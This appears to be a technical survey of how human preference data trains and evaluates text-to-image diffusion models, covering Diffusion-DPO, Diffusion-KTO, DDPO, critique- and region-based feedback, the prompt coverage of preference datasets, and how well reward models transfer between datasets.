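An image that wins a comparison is only better than the one shown beside it, so it may not be a good example to train on. The simplest way to use Pick-a-Pic is to discard the losers and continue ordinary training on the winners. *InPO* (2025) reports that this fails for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a 2023 model, because the Pick-a-Pic images are worse than the ones SDXL already makes.

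### How pooling hides disagreement

Imagine a pair of portraits, one in warm light and one in cold light. Among the raters, 60% like warm light and pick A with probability 0.9. The other 40% like cold light and pick B with probability 0.9. The share of all votes that go to A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and the score gap that fits this share is log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. Within each group the gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, in opposite directions.

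If everyone instead had the same weak preference and picked A with probability 0.58, the pooled votes and the fitted gap of 0.32 would be the same. But in the first case, switching from A to B would please 40% of people a lot and annoy the other 60% just as much, while in the second hardly anyone would mind.

Agreement rates between raters don't distinguish the two cases either, because two people chosen at random would agree on the pair about 51% of the time in both. Asking the same person twice does, provided she doesn't remember her first answer. She would repeat her choice 82% of the time in the divided public and 51% of the time in the indifferent one.

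Groups can also have preferences that no set of scores fits. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that the Bradley–Terry model assumes transitivity, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. This fails if, for example, three equal groups rank the images A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

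Hu and colleagues' alternative trains an image model to win comparisons against its own earlier outputs, so in principle it needs no single score. But each new pair still has to be judged, and if a developer uses an ordinary reward model for this, it scores each image separately and the resulting preferences are transitive again. It is also unclear how common cycles are among real image preferences, whereas simple disagreement is common in every dataset where it was measured.

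### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trains an image model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models. The derivation has five steps, and *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first four for generative models in general.

1. Start from a goal that rewards high scores and penalises leaving the original model. Let *p*(*x* | *c*) be the probability that the model in training generates image *x* for prompt *c*, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> the same probability for a frozen copy of the original. The goal is to maximise

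   average of *r*(*c*, *x*) − β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>ref</sub>),

   where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the size of the penalty.

2. This problem has an exact solution,

   *p*\*(*x* | *c*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x* | *c*) × e<sup>*r*(*c*, *x*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*c*),

   where *Z*(*c*) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The ideal model makes the same images as the original, but makes high-scoring ones more often.

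3. Rearranging gives the score in terms of the two models:

   *r*(*c*, *x*) = β log[*p*\*(*x* | *c*) / *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x* | *c*)] + β log *Z*(*c*).

An image has a high implied reward if the fine-tuned model is more likely to generate it than the original model was.

4. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both images have the same prompt, so the term with *Z*(*c*), which would be very hard to compute, cancels. For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, the loss is

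   −log σ(β log[*p*(*w*) / *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*w*)] − β log[*p*(*l*) / *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*l*)]).

5. Replace the probabilities with denoising errors. A diffusion model can reach the same image by a huge number of paths from noise, and computing the image's probability would mean adding up all of them. Wallace and colleagues used a bound instead, and got the noisy images they needed by adding noise to *w* and *l*. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, give the resulting loss, which in simpler notation is

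   −log σ(−β*T*ω<sub>*t*</sub> × [(*e*<sup>*w*</sup> − *e*<sub>ref</sub><sup>*w*</sup>) − (*e*<sup>*l*</sup> − *e*<sub>ref</sub><sup>*l*</sup>)]).

Here *e* is the squared error in predicting the added noise, *T* is the number of denoising steps, and ω<sub>*t*</sub> is a weight for the noise level.

The cancellation in step 4 is also why pairs can't show whether both images are good, but the method works because it doesn't require that information.

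The software adds noise to both images in a pair and has the new model and the frozen one predict that noise. It then adjusts the new model's weights so that its error, relative to the frozen model's, is lower on the winner than on the loser. If the frozen model's error is 0.20 on both images, a new model with errors of 0.18 on the winner and 0.21 on the loser has a gap of 0.03. A new model with errors of 0.21 and 0.26 has a gap of 0.05 and therefore a lower loss, although it predicts the winner's noise worse than the frozen model does. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows the winner's error rising this way in real training runs, along with oversaturated and distorted images.

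Step 2 also shows that this kind of training can amplify a small majority preference, even when the votes hide strong disagreement. Suppose the original model makes the warm and cold portraits equally often, and the score gap is the 0.32 from the pooled votes. At β = 1, the ideal model makes the warm portrait 58% of the time, matching the votes. At β = 0.1, it makes the warm portrait 96% of the time. This does little harm if the public barely cares, but if 40% of people strongly prefer cold light, they almost never get it.

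Most pairs in real datasets have only one vote. The loss for a single vote always falls as the gap widens, so the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite. Liu and colleagues list overfitting to the preference dataset among DPO's known weaknesses. In practice, a small learning rate, a limited number of updates and the other pairs in the dataset keep the gap finite.

#### Training data and tests with people

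Wallace and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. They removed the ties, about 12% of the pairs, and kept 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024), which reuses their setup.

Removing ties is convenient because the loss needs a winner and a loser, but it discards over 100,000 judgements that the difference between two images didn't matter much. If users often choose a tie when two images differ only in the colour of a door, PickScore can learn to ignore the colour, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains only on pairs in which someone chose a winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that developers usually build DPO datasets from clear preferences only. It tests two older statistical models that give a tie its own probability, Rao-Kupper and Davidson,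 on translation and summarisation but not on images.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) includes an early test of Diffusion-DPO with human voters. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied the method to versions of their model with 2 and 8 billion parameters, training small added matrices instead of the whole network. Each comparison used 128 prompts with about three votes per prompt. The developers concluded that the method had tuned both models to human preference, and they also noticed more attractive images and better spelling. With under 400 votes per comparison, the test was large enough to detect a clear improvement but too small to show much about which kinds of prompt benefited.

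Many later papers rely on automatic tests. For example, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains on Pick-a-Pic v2 and compares models using five scorers, including PickScore. A higher PickScore after training on Pick-a-Pic shows that the model has learned something from that dataset's labels, but it is weaker evidence that other people would like the images more.

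Lee and colleagues extended DPO to generators that make an image in a few steps, and human raters favoured their method. These generators often have no usable denoising errors, so step 5 isn't available. Instead, the method generates many images with both the new and the frozen model, and estimates the probability of the winner and the loser from how many of these images lie close to each one. A separate image encoder determines what counts as close, so what the method learns from a preference depends partly on which differences that encoder detects.

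#### Which part of the image decided the vote?

Diffusion-DPO applies each label evenly to the whole image. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, but the loss also rewards its pose, background and lighting.

ToPO gives some image regions and noise levels more weight than others. It adds the same noise to both images in a preference pair and finds where the frozen model's errors differ most. It then uses the model's attention maps, which connect prompt words to image regions, to give more weight to differences that involve those words. In a blind study on SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. Flattening or shuffling the weights reduced performance, so their placement seems to matter.

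This is good evidence that spreading a label evenly is wasteful, but ToPO doesn't recover the rater's reason. It assumes that differences connected to the prompt are more likely to have decided the vote. If a user chose the robot image for its beautiful background, ToPO puts less weight on the background, and the pairwise label can't reveal the mistake.

### Diffusion-KTO: one label per image

Diffusion-KTO replaces pairs with a good or bad label for each image, such as a like or a dislike. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, start from the same implied reward as Diffusion-DPO. Instead of comparing a winner with a loser, they compare each image's implied reward with a reference point, which they estimate from unrelated examples in the same batch. Training maximises the average of

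σ(*y* × (implied reward − reference point)),

where *y* is +1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one. Good images move above the reference point and bad ones move below it. The function σ is steepest near zero, so images close to the reference point have the most influence, while images far from it, on either side, have little.

The shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Li and colleagues also tried purely risk-averse and purely risk-seeking functions, but found that the prospect-theory shape worked best.

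Real likes and dislikes would record whether a rater finds each image good, which pairs don't. Our rater could dislike both pictures of the baker, one for its two loaves and the other for its six-fingered hand. The model would then learn to avoid both, whereas a pair would push it towards the less bad one. But the dislikes alone wouldn't show the model what a better picture of the baker looks like, and people differ in how good an image has to be before they like it.

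Li and colleagues had no good-or-bad labels for individual images in their main experiment, so they made them from the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic v2. They labeled an image good if it had won at least one comparison and bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. Comparisons show only relative quality, so this method labels a poor image good if it beat a worse one, and an excellent image bad if it lost its only comparison.

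In a user study with Stable Diffusion 1.5, people still preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those from the original model, a model trained only on winners, and the released Diffusion-DPO model. In automatic comparisons with Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO won 78.4% of the time on ImageReward and 74.2% on the aesthetic predictor, but only 53.2% on CLIP. Its images were probably more attractive without following the prompt much better. The experiment shows that a method can learn without paired labels, but it doesn't test how well it would learn from real likes, which people give for many reasons.

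### Filtering, weighting and reinforcement learning with scores

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to train an image model on numerical scores. In each, the model generates images, a scorer rates them, and training continues on the rated images.

Filtering keeps only images that score at least a threshold *C* and trains on them as usual. With the baker's aesthetic scores of 7 and 5 and a threshold of 6.5, it keeps only image A. Weighting keeps every image but multiplies its training loss by a factor proportional to e<sup>β*r*</sup>. A larger β makes the score matter more here, the opposite of its role in DPO. At β = 1, image A counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as image B. Black and colleagues note that the theory behind this weighting requires exact log-probabilities, which the ordinary denoising loss only approximates.

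Their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision. The model has a prompt and a noisy image, and "decides" on a slightly less noisy image by drawing it from a normal distribution. The probability of each such draw is easy to compute exactly, even though the probability of the finished image isn't. The scorer rates only the final image, and the update is the average of

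(sum over steps of ∇ log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *c*)) × *r*(*c*, *x*<sub>0</sub>),

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the image at step *t*, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the finished image, and ∇ log *p* is the change in the weights that makes a draw more likely. Every step that led to a high-scoring image becomes more likely, whether or not that particular step helped. A second version reuses each batch of images for several updates and limits how far the model can move before it generates new ones.

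DDPO beat the weighting methods in Black and colleagues' tests. It works with any score, because it uses only the score's value. In two of their tasks, the score depended only on the image's file size after compression, with smaller files scoring higher in one task and larger files in the other.

On average, DDPO learns from the differences in score between images for the same prompt, including the size of those differences. It doesn't learn from the absolute level of the scores, which pairs can't supply. Adding 2 to the score of every image for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible images must sum to one, so they can't all increase. A fixed filtering threshold does depend on the absolute level, so it can remove nearly every image made for a gloomy prompt.

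#### Why a score without the prompt can't teach faithfulness

Black and colleagues used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, as one of their rewards. It ranks two images the same way whether the prompt is "two loaves" or "three loaves", so training on its score can't teach the model which image belongs to which prompt.

The formula from step 2 makes this precise. With a score *r*(*x*) that ignores the prompt, the ideal model is

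*p*\*(*x* | *c*) ∝ *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x* | *c*) × e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup>.

The prompt appears only in the original model's part, so any faithfulness to it comes from that part, and the score can easily reduce that faithfulness. Suppose the original model responds to "three loaves" with images like A and B equally often. If A scores 7 and B scores 5, then with β = 1 the share of images with three loaves, like B, falls from 50% to 12%.

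Filtering a model's own images with such a score does similar damage. It keeps an attractive picture of two loaves paired with a prompt that asked for three, and further training then teaches the model to draw two loaves when asked for three. The problem is less direct when developers filter captioned photographs from the web, because those captions weren't prompts that a model failed to follow. But a score that ignores captions can't remove the wrong ones either.

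Black and colleagues rewarded images for faithfulness to the prompt. LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, described each image, and they scored the image by how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. This method needs no human labels, but it can only reward details that appear in LLaVA's description. A description with "two loaves" might also count as very similar to a prompt with "three loaves".

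### Turning written feedback into training

A denoising loss can't use written feedback such as "give him another loaf" directly, so recent methods convert it into a change to the image or the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Rich Preference Optimization (RPO), changes the image:

1. A critic model, LLaVA-Critic, writes about how a generated image departs from its prompt.
2. A second model turns the critique into an editing instruction.
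3. An image editor applies the instruction while keeping most of the picture as it was.
4. A reward model decides which of the two versions is better.
5. Diffusion-DPO trains on the resulting pair.

The final label is an ordinary pairwise preference, but the pair also shows part of the reason for it. If the edited image of the baker differs from the original only by a third loaf, a preference for it can hardly be about the lighting. Two images made from different random noise rarely allow such a clean comparison.

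The fourth step can undo this. ImageReward scored about 60% of the edited images higher than the originals, and when an edit scored lower, RPO reversed the pair and treated the original as the winner. Some of the lower-scoring edits were no doubt failures. But if ImageReward scored an edit lower because it favors the original composition with two loaves, the image model learns the opposite of the critique.

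Critiques don't always help either. GPT-4o wrote better editing instructions directly from the image than after writing its own critique, although LLaVA-Critic's critiques did improve its instructions. Zhao and colleagues measured the instructions' quality by reward models' scores for the edited images, and tested their fine-tuned models the same way, so these results don't show whether people would agree.

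*UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses critiques to revise the prompt. One model critiques an image for its match to the prompt, its lettering and its visual quality, and another rewrites the prompt with the corrections. The image model then generates a new image from the revised prompt, and this image is used to check whether the example should be included in training. During training, a teacher receives the revised prompt and a student learns to match the teacher's predictions. For the baker, the teacher's prompt might specify one loaf under each arm and a third in his hands, and the student would learn to produce such pictures without the extra wording.

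In a few sentences of the instructions for critiquing and rewriting, the developers state a preference for natural lighting and moderate contrast in suitable photographic scenes. This aesthetic preference therefore comes from the developers rather than from raters.

Models wrote the critiques in both methods. Neither these methods nor the regional methods below train an image model directly on critiques from photography forums. A forum comment could replace the critic's text in RPO, since a comment like "crop out the branch on the left" is already an editing instruction.

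### Turning marked regions into training

Marked regions are easier to use than prose because they share coordinates with the image. People can't mark every image that a model makes during training, so developers train a second model to predict the marks. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) turns such predictions into a mask and fine-tunes the image model to make changes mainly inside it. It has no human marks for sexualised or violent content, so it uses the regions that most influenced an ordinary classifier's score.

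*ImageDoctor* (2025) predicts both scores and a map of faults, and uses them in a training method called DenseFlow-GRPO. GRPO methods generate a group of images for one prompt and subtract the group's average score from each image's score. *ImageDoctor* reports better results with the map than with scores alone.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, examined the public code for DenseFlow-GRPO and found that the map only weakens the update in faulty regions. This is sensible when an image scores above average overall, because it keeps training from reinforcing a fault such as a sixth finger. When the image scores below average, training pushes the model away from it, but the same rule weakens that push on the finger.

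Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, SDG-30K, to give faulty regions a lower reward. 112 people looked at 30,096 images from four recent generators, drew boxes around faults and mismatches with the prompt, and wrote a short explanation of each in Chinese. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the explanations into English, expanded them, and rated each fault's importance from 1 to 100. A smaller model then learned to produce the boxes, explanations and ratings for new images.

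Their training method, BoxFlow-GRPO, starts with an overall score *R* from an existing reward model and subtracts a penalty inside each box. For a rendering fault, the penalty is

0.5 × (spread of scores in the group) × (importance / 100),

and for a mismatch with the prompt the first number is 0.05. Suppose image B has an overall score of 0.70, the spread is 0.10, and the six-fingered hand has an importance of 80. The reward is then 0.66 at the hand and 0.70 everywhere else. A missing loaf of equal importance would lower the reward inside its box by only 0.004. Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller number because the average mismatch box covers nearly ten times the area of a fault box. They tried three settings, and only this one improved all five of their measures.

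The written explanations help train the model that finds the faults, but BoxFlow-GRPO uses only the boxes, their types and their importance. It makes the same update for "the hand has six fingers" and "the hand is blurred" if the box and the importance are the same. The importance ratings come from Gemini, although people who rated 500 of the faults mostly gave similar ratings.

The boxes are uncertain. When 16 other people marked the test images again, their boxes matched the originals poorly, scoring 0.28 out of 1 for rendering faults and 0.41 for mismatches. Two boxes counted as a match only if their overlap was at least half of their combined area, which is strict for something as small as a finger. BoxFlow-GRPO also compares rewards at the same position across eight images of one prompt, even though that position may be a hand in one image and a door in another.

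### Labels and methods compared

| Label | What it can identify | What it can't identify | Methods that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Which of two images for one prompt people choose more often | The reason; whether either image is good; whether a near-even vote means disagreement or indifference | PickScore, Diffusion-DPO, ToPO; Diffusion-KTO after conversion |
| Tie | That a user had no strong preference | Whether both images were good or both bad | PickScore; Diffusion-DPO discards it |
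| Ranking | The order of several images for one prompt | The reason; whether any of the images is good | Plackett–Luce reward models; pairwise methods after conversion |
| Good or bad label | Whether an image passes one person's standard | How good it is; whether two people share a standard | Diffusion-KTO |
| Aesthetic score without a prompt | How much raters like an image on average | Whether it matches the prompt; the reason; disagreement, once averaged | Filtering, weighting, DDPO |
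| Score given with the prompt | How well an image does on the scale for that prompt | Which part of the image raised or lowered it | Filtering, weighting, DDPO |
| Critique | The reasons a critic chose to mention | Whether anything unmentioned is fine; how much each point matters | RPO and *UniEvo-VL*, both with critiques written by models |
| Marked region | Where raters saw a fault | How much the fault matters, unless someone also rates it | *Focus-N-Fix*, DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO, through a model that predicts the marks |

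## Which prompts do the datasets cover, and what do they leave out?

All of these methods learn from images made for particular prompts. If a dataset has no prompts for company logos, a reward model trained on it will still score logos, but it will extrapolate from other images, such as portraits and landscapes. The prompts in the main preference datasets come from only a few sources, and several datasets share them.

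| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Where they are used |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | Early users of Stable Diffusion on Discord, 2022 | ImageRewardDB; 74% of HPD v2's training prompts; part of HPDv3 |
| COCO | People describing everyday photographs | 26% of HPD v2's training prompts; part of HPDv3 |
| Pick-a-Pic's app | Volunteers who came through social media | Pick-a-Pic; RichHF-18K |
| Midjourney | Users of a commercial generator | HPDv3 |

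The shares for HPD v2 are calculated from its 107,515 training prompts, of which 28,172 come from COCO. HPDv3 reused 103,700 prompts from HPD v2. HPD v1 also comes from a Stable Diffusion server on Discord, so four of the six datasets depend to some degree on the same early community.

### What early users asked for

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images and 1.8 million distinct prompts, taken from messages in channels of the official Stable Diffusion server where a bot made images on request. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, count about 10,000 users in this data, which covers two weeks of August 2022. The median user wrote 54 prompts, but the mean is about 150 because some wrote thousands.

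Wang and colleagues mapped the DiffusionDB prompts by their CLIP vectors and found two large groups, one about art and one about photography. The photography group split further into objects and celebrities. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) reports the word "portrait" in 412,547 DiffusionDB prompts, which would be about 23% of the distinct ones.

Many prompts also end with a string of style words. Wu and colleagues found "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for commercial artists, in 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts, and the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski in 15.0%. McCormack and colleagues found him in only 9.58% of the prompts that name a person. The two figures can't both be right as described, since his share of the prompts with names must be at least as high as his share of all prompts. The software that picked out the names may have missed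 some. He is still far ahead of the next artist on McCormack and colleagues' list, who has 1.43%. Nine of the ten most-named artists are men, and five are based in the United States.

According to McCormack and colleagues, early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended phrases like these, and users needed them to get good images from the first versions. "Artstation" was also common in Midjourney prompts in mid-2022, but by late 2023 it was no longer among the ten most common phrases there, and "white background" was first. The 2022 prompts therefore reflect both users' tastes and workarounds for a model that few people still use.

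Some popular subjects hardly appear in the datasets. Hartwig and colleagues found "logo" among the five most frequent words in the Midjourney prompts they analysed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they overlooked logos and graphic design in HPD v2. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) sorted prompts from February 2024 into 81 topics, including logos, anime characters, hairstyles, lingerie and several kinds of explicit sexual content. Dataset makers try to exclude explicit prompts, so a preference dataset will differ from actual use even if its makers sample everything else well.

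Researchers can reduce the imbalance by sampling. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) started from 100,000 random DiffusionDB prompts, had GPT-4 label each one by subject, style and logical relationship (such as number or position), then sampled to balance the categories. This gives subjects such as food or vehicles more weight, but it can't add kinds of prompts that DiffusionDB's users didn't write.

### Everyday captions

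COCO has the opposite problem. Its captions describe ordinary objects and people in amateur photographs, but Kirstain and colleagues argue that people mostly use image generators to depict fictional things that can't be photographed. They recommend testing models on Pick-a-Pic prompts instead. Those prompts are closer to what users want, but they come only from people interested enough to try a research app.

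HPD v2 combines fantasy prompts from Discord with everyday captions from COCO, which supply all of its photo prompts. The dataset therefore has many painted dragons and photographed kitchens, but probably few photorealistic dragons or painted kitchens. A model trained on it could easily learn that photographs should look mundane.

### Nearly everything is in English

Wang and colleagues ran a language detector on DiffusionDB and classed 98.3% of the distinct prompts as English. The next most common languages were German (about 5,200 prompts), French (4,600), Italian (3,200) and Spanish (3,000). McCormack and colleagues found far fewer non-English prompts in DiffusionDB, with about 400 in French (0.027%). Automatic detectors are unreliable on prompts that contain only a few words or a list of names, so the smaller counts are rough. In the 2023 Midjourney data, 99.13% of prompts were in English.

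Many of the users may still have had a first language other than English, because Stable Diffusion learned mostly from images with English captions, which gave them a good reason to write in English. We therefore can't tell from the prompts where the users came from, or what they would have asked for in their own language. Reward models trained on these datasets also get very little evidence about prompts in other languages. Even an English prompt that mentions a sari or a tagine may come from someone who has only seen pictures of one.

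### Why ChatGPT rewrote the prompts

Wu and colleagues had three complaints about DiffusionDB's style words. A model that wasn't trained on ArtStation images can't respond to "artstation", so testing it on such prompts is unfair. Some style words contradict each other, which confuses raters. And the same few words occur so often that they skew both training and evaluation.

ChatGPT was asked to remove anything unrelated to a prompt's main content, such as resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, authors and online platforms, and to describe the rest in one sentence. One example is a request for a high fantasy image of the goddess Isis in the style of two named illustrators, as a Renaissance oil painting that is also realist and hyperrealist. ChatGPT rewrote it as "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis."

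The new sentence is easier to judge, but ChatGPT removed the requests for an oil painting and for fantasy, and added "regal". A rater can't mark down a photograph of a museum statue for being the wrong medium. In the other example, the user wanted the actor Robert Redford as a *Star Wars* character. ChatGPT kept the character and the words "digital painting" but dropped Redford, so the cleaning can also change the subject, and it treats the medium inconsistently.

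The image models also received the cleaned prompts, so HPD v2 contains little evidence about how well images follow requests for a particular style. This matters for a reward model that will later score images for unedited prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT might introduce its own bias, although they saw no sign of one.

They also removed prompts that scored above 0.4 on a detector of unsafe text, then applied DALL·E 2's stricter safety checker. Wang and colleagues had checked what appears to be the same text detector by hand, with a cut-off of 0.5. Only 36% of the prompts it flagged were unsuitable, and it missed about a third of the unsuitable ones. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the prompts the filter removes are harmless. If those are mostly about, say, surgery or life drawing, these subjects become rarer in the dataset.

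### HPDv3's twelve categories

Ma and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt at wider coverage with HPDv3. They sorted the prompts in JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney prompts and images, into twelve categories: characters, arts, design, architecture, animals, natural scenery, transportation, products, plants, food, science and others. They then collected about 5 million photographs from the internet and selected 57,759 so that each category had roughly the same share as in JourneyDB. A vision-language model described each photograph, and they used the descriptions as prompts. In their charts, the category shares in HPDv3 match those in JourneyDB more closely than the shares in HPD v2, ImageRewardDB or Pick-a-Pic do.

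Products, plants and food are useful additions. But HPDv3 was built to match JourneyDB, so the fact that it comes closest shows that the method worked. It doesn't show that the prompts represent what people in general want, because JourneyDB's prompts come from Midjourney users, another self-selected group.

The new prompts are also narrower than their categories suggest, because they are captions of attractive pictures. Ma and colleagues kept only the photographs with high aesthetic scores in each category. They trained their own predictor to score them because LAION's strongly favoured oil paintings. A cluttered desk or a badly lit car park was therefore unlikely to become a prompt, although someone illustrating a news story might well need a picture of one.

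The HPSv3 paper tests image models on 1,000 prompts from each category, so food counts as much as characters. Ten of the eleven models get a lower average score for design than for characters from the HPSv3 reward model. The gap could come from HPSv3 rather than the image models, because a reward model trained on pairs doesn't reliably compare images made from different prompts.

### An audit of Pick-a-Pic

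Categories and word counts describe what users asked for, which can be quite different from what the images show. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced Concept2Concept, a tool that finds objects and other concepts in images and counts which ones occur together. They applied it to ten random samples of 1,000 examples each from the training set of Pick-a-Pic v1. For each example they used the image the user preferred, or one of the two at random if the user chose a tie.

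They found pornography, sexualised images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. The prompts in their published examples did not explicitly ask for sexual content.

Kirstain and colleagues used a list of forbidden phrases to block prompts in the app and to clean the data afterwards. The list could only check text, so it missed sexual content that appeared only in the images. The ten samples cover at most 1.7% of the training examples, so the whole dataset very probably contained more sexual images.

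Automatic image filters would have helped only partly. The DiffusionDB paper tested a classifier for sexual images and estimated that it caught about 30% of the unsuitable ones, after correcting for how the test images were chosen. Fewer than a third of the images the classifier flagged were unsuitable.

Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that these examples reward an image model for making similar content. That is true of each example where the user picked a sexualised image over one that wasn't. But a user who saw two sexualised images could only pick one, declare a tie or change the prompt. The samples leave out the rejected images, so they don't show whether users chose sexualised images more often than they rejected them. Counting both would settle this. The answer affects how much of a problem this is for PickScore, but not whether the abuse material should have been in a public dataset.

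Abdel Magid and colleagues sent Pick-a-Pic's makers the identifiers of the rows they had flagged, and the makers promptly took the dataset offline. This didn't remove copies other researchers had already downloaded, or change models already trained on the data. HPSv3, published the following year, was still trained partly on Pick-a-Pic.

### Do reward models transfer between datasets?

If these differences in prompts matter, a reward model trained on one dataset should predict choices in another less accurately. Kirstain and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 on Pick-a-Pic's test set, where chance is 56.8%. PickScore scored 70.5%, HPS, which was trained on HPD v1, scored 66.7%, and ImageReward scored 61.1%. Plain CLIP scored 60.8%, so ImageReward's training on human rankings gave it almost no advantage here.

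Those models differ in design as well as in data. Ma and colleagues removed that difference in 2025 by training the same model, HPSv3, on each of three older datasets and on their own mix. The figures are the percentage of choices predicted correctly:

| Trained on | ImageRewardDB test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
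| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPD v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| Full mix | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Of the models in the first three rows, the one trained on a dataset always does best on that dataset's test. It beats the better of the other two by 6.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, 2.9 on ImageRewardDB and 1.8 on HPD v2. What a model learns from one dataset carries over only partly to the others.

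Of the 1.5 million pairs in the last row's training mix, 720,000 come from the three older datasets, which gives the model an advantage on their tests. Another 652,000 went through the same annotation process as the HPDv3 test pairs, which gives it an advantage on that test too. Ma and colleagues take the row as evidence that HPDv3 is the better dataset, but training only on those 652,000 pairs would be a fairer comparison.

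The choice of starting model also has a large effect on accuracy. When both were trained on the full mix, the larger vision-language model behind HPSv3 was 13.4 points more accurate than CLIP on the HPDv3 test. Training the larger model on the full mix instead of HPD v2 raised its accuracy by 10.3 points. Attributing the whole gap between two published reward models to their datasets could therefore be badly wrong.

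Ranking whole image models is easier, and a change of prompts seems to do less harm there. PickScore was trained on prompts from Pick-a-Pic's users, but when Kirstain and colleagues used it to rank nine models on 100 COCO captions, its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.917. FID, the older statistical measure, had a correlation of −0.900, so it ranked the models in nearly the reverse order.

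The choice of test prompts can change a model's rank. Wu and colleagues used HPS v2, their reward model, to score twenty image models on 800 prompts in each of four styles. DeepFloyd-XL tied for second place on photo prompts but came ninth on concept art. It would have looked mediocre on a leaderboard with only DiffusionDB-style prompts. The drop might partly reflect how HPS v2 scores concept art rather than the quality of the images.

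### Prompts, generators or raters?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prompts. When a model trained on HPD v2 is tested on Pick-a-Pic, the prompts are unedited instead of cleaned, the images come from models closely related to Stable Diffusion instead of nine varied models, and the preferences come from users instead of paid raters. Any of these differences could lower the model's accuracy.

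The effect of the generators is the easiest to see. HPS v2 correctly predicts 83.3% of raters' choices on HPD v2's test set but only 65.7% on ImageRewardDB's. Both test sets use hired raters and take most of their prompts from DiffusionDB, although only HPD v2's prompts were cleaned. The weaker generators in HPD v2 are the most likely cause of the gap, and they also explain much of the higher agreement among HPD v2's raters.

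The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images without using the prompt, so it helps to check how much a test depends on prompts. Wu and colleagues report that it predicts 76.8% of choices on HPD v2, more than ImageReward's 74.0%, but only 57.4% on ImageRewardDB. Much of the accuracy on HPD v2 must come from recognising unattractive or badly made images, so a reward model could do well there while being poor at matching images to prompts.

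Who rates the images also seems to matter. On Pick-a-Pic, every model trained only on hired raters' labels scores between 61% and 65%, including the reward model for MHP and the two retrained versions of HPSv3. HPS reached 66.7% after training on only 25,205 choices, but those came from users judging images for their own prompts, as in Pick-a-Pic. This fits the idea that users share some preferences that paid raters with written instructions don't reproduce. The evidence is thin, because HPS leads the best of the other models by about 12 examples out of 500 and the scores come from different papers.

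There is less evidence that the wording of the prompts matters. The versions of HPSv3 trained on ImageRewardDB and HPD v2 both score 64.4% on Pick-a-Pic, even though ImageRewardDB's prompts are full of style words and HPD v2's are tidy sentences from ChatGPT. A test of this size could still miss a difference of about two points.

HPD v2 would allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher could train on either its COCO or its DiffusionDB prompts and test on the other group. Both groups used the same image models and the same team of raters, so any loss of accuracy would come mostly from the prompts.

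Even that experiment would only cover subjects already in the data. The test sets come from the same sources as the training sets, so high accuracy on all of them doesn't show how accurate a model would be on logos or prompts in Hindi. Measuring that would take new labels, for example from designers comparing logos and Hindi speakers judging images for prompts they wrote themselves.

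## Do the labels favour some people and faces over others?

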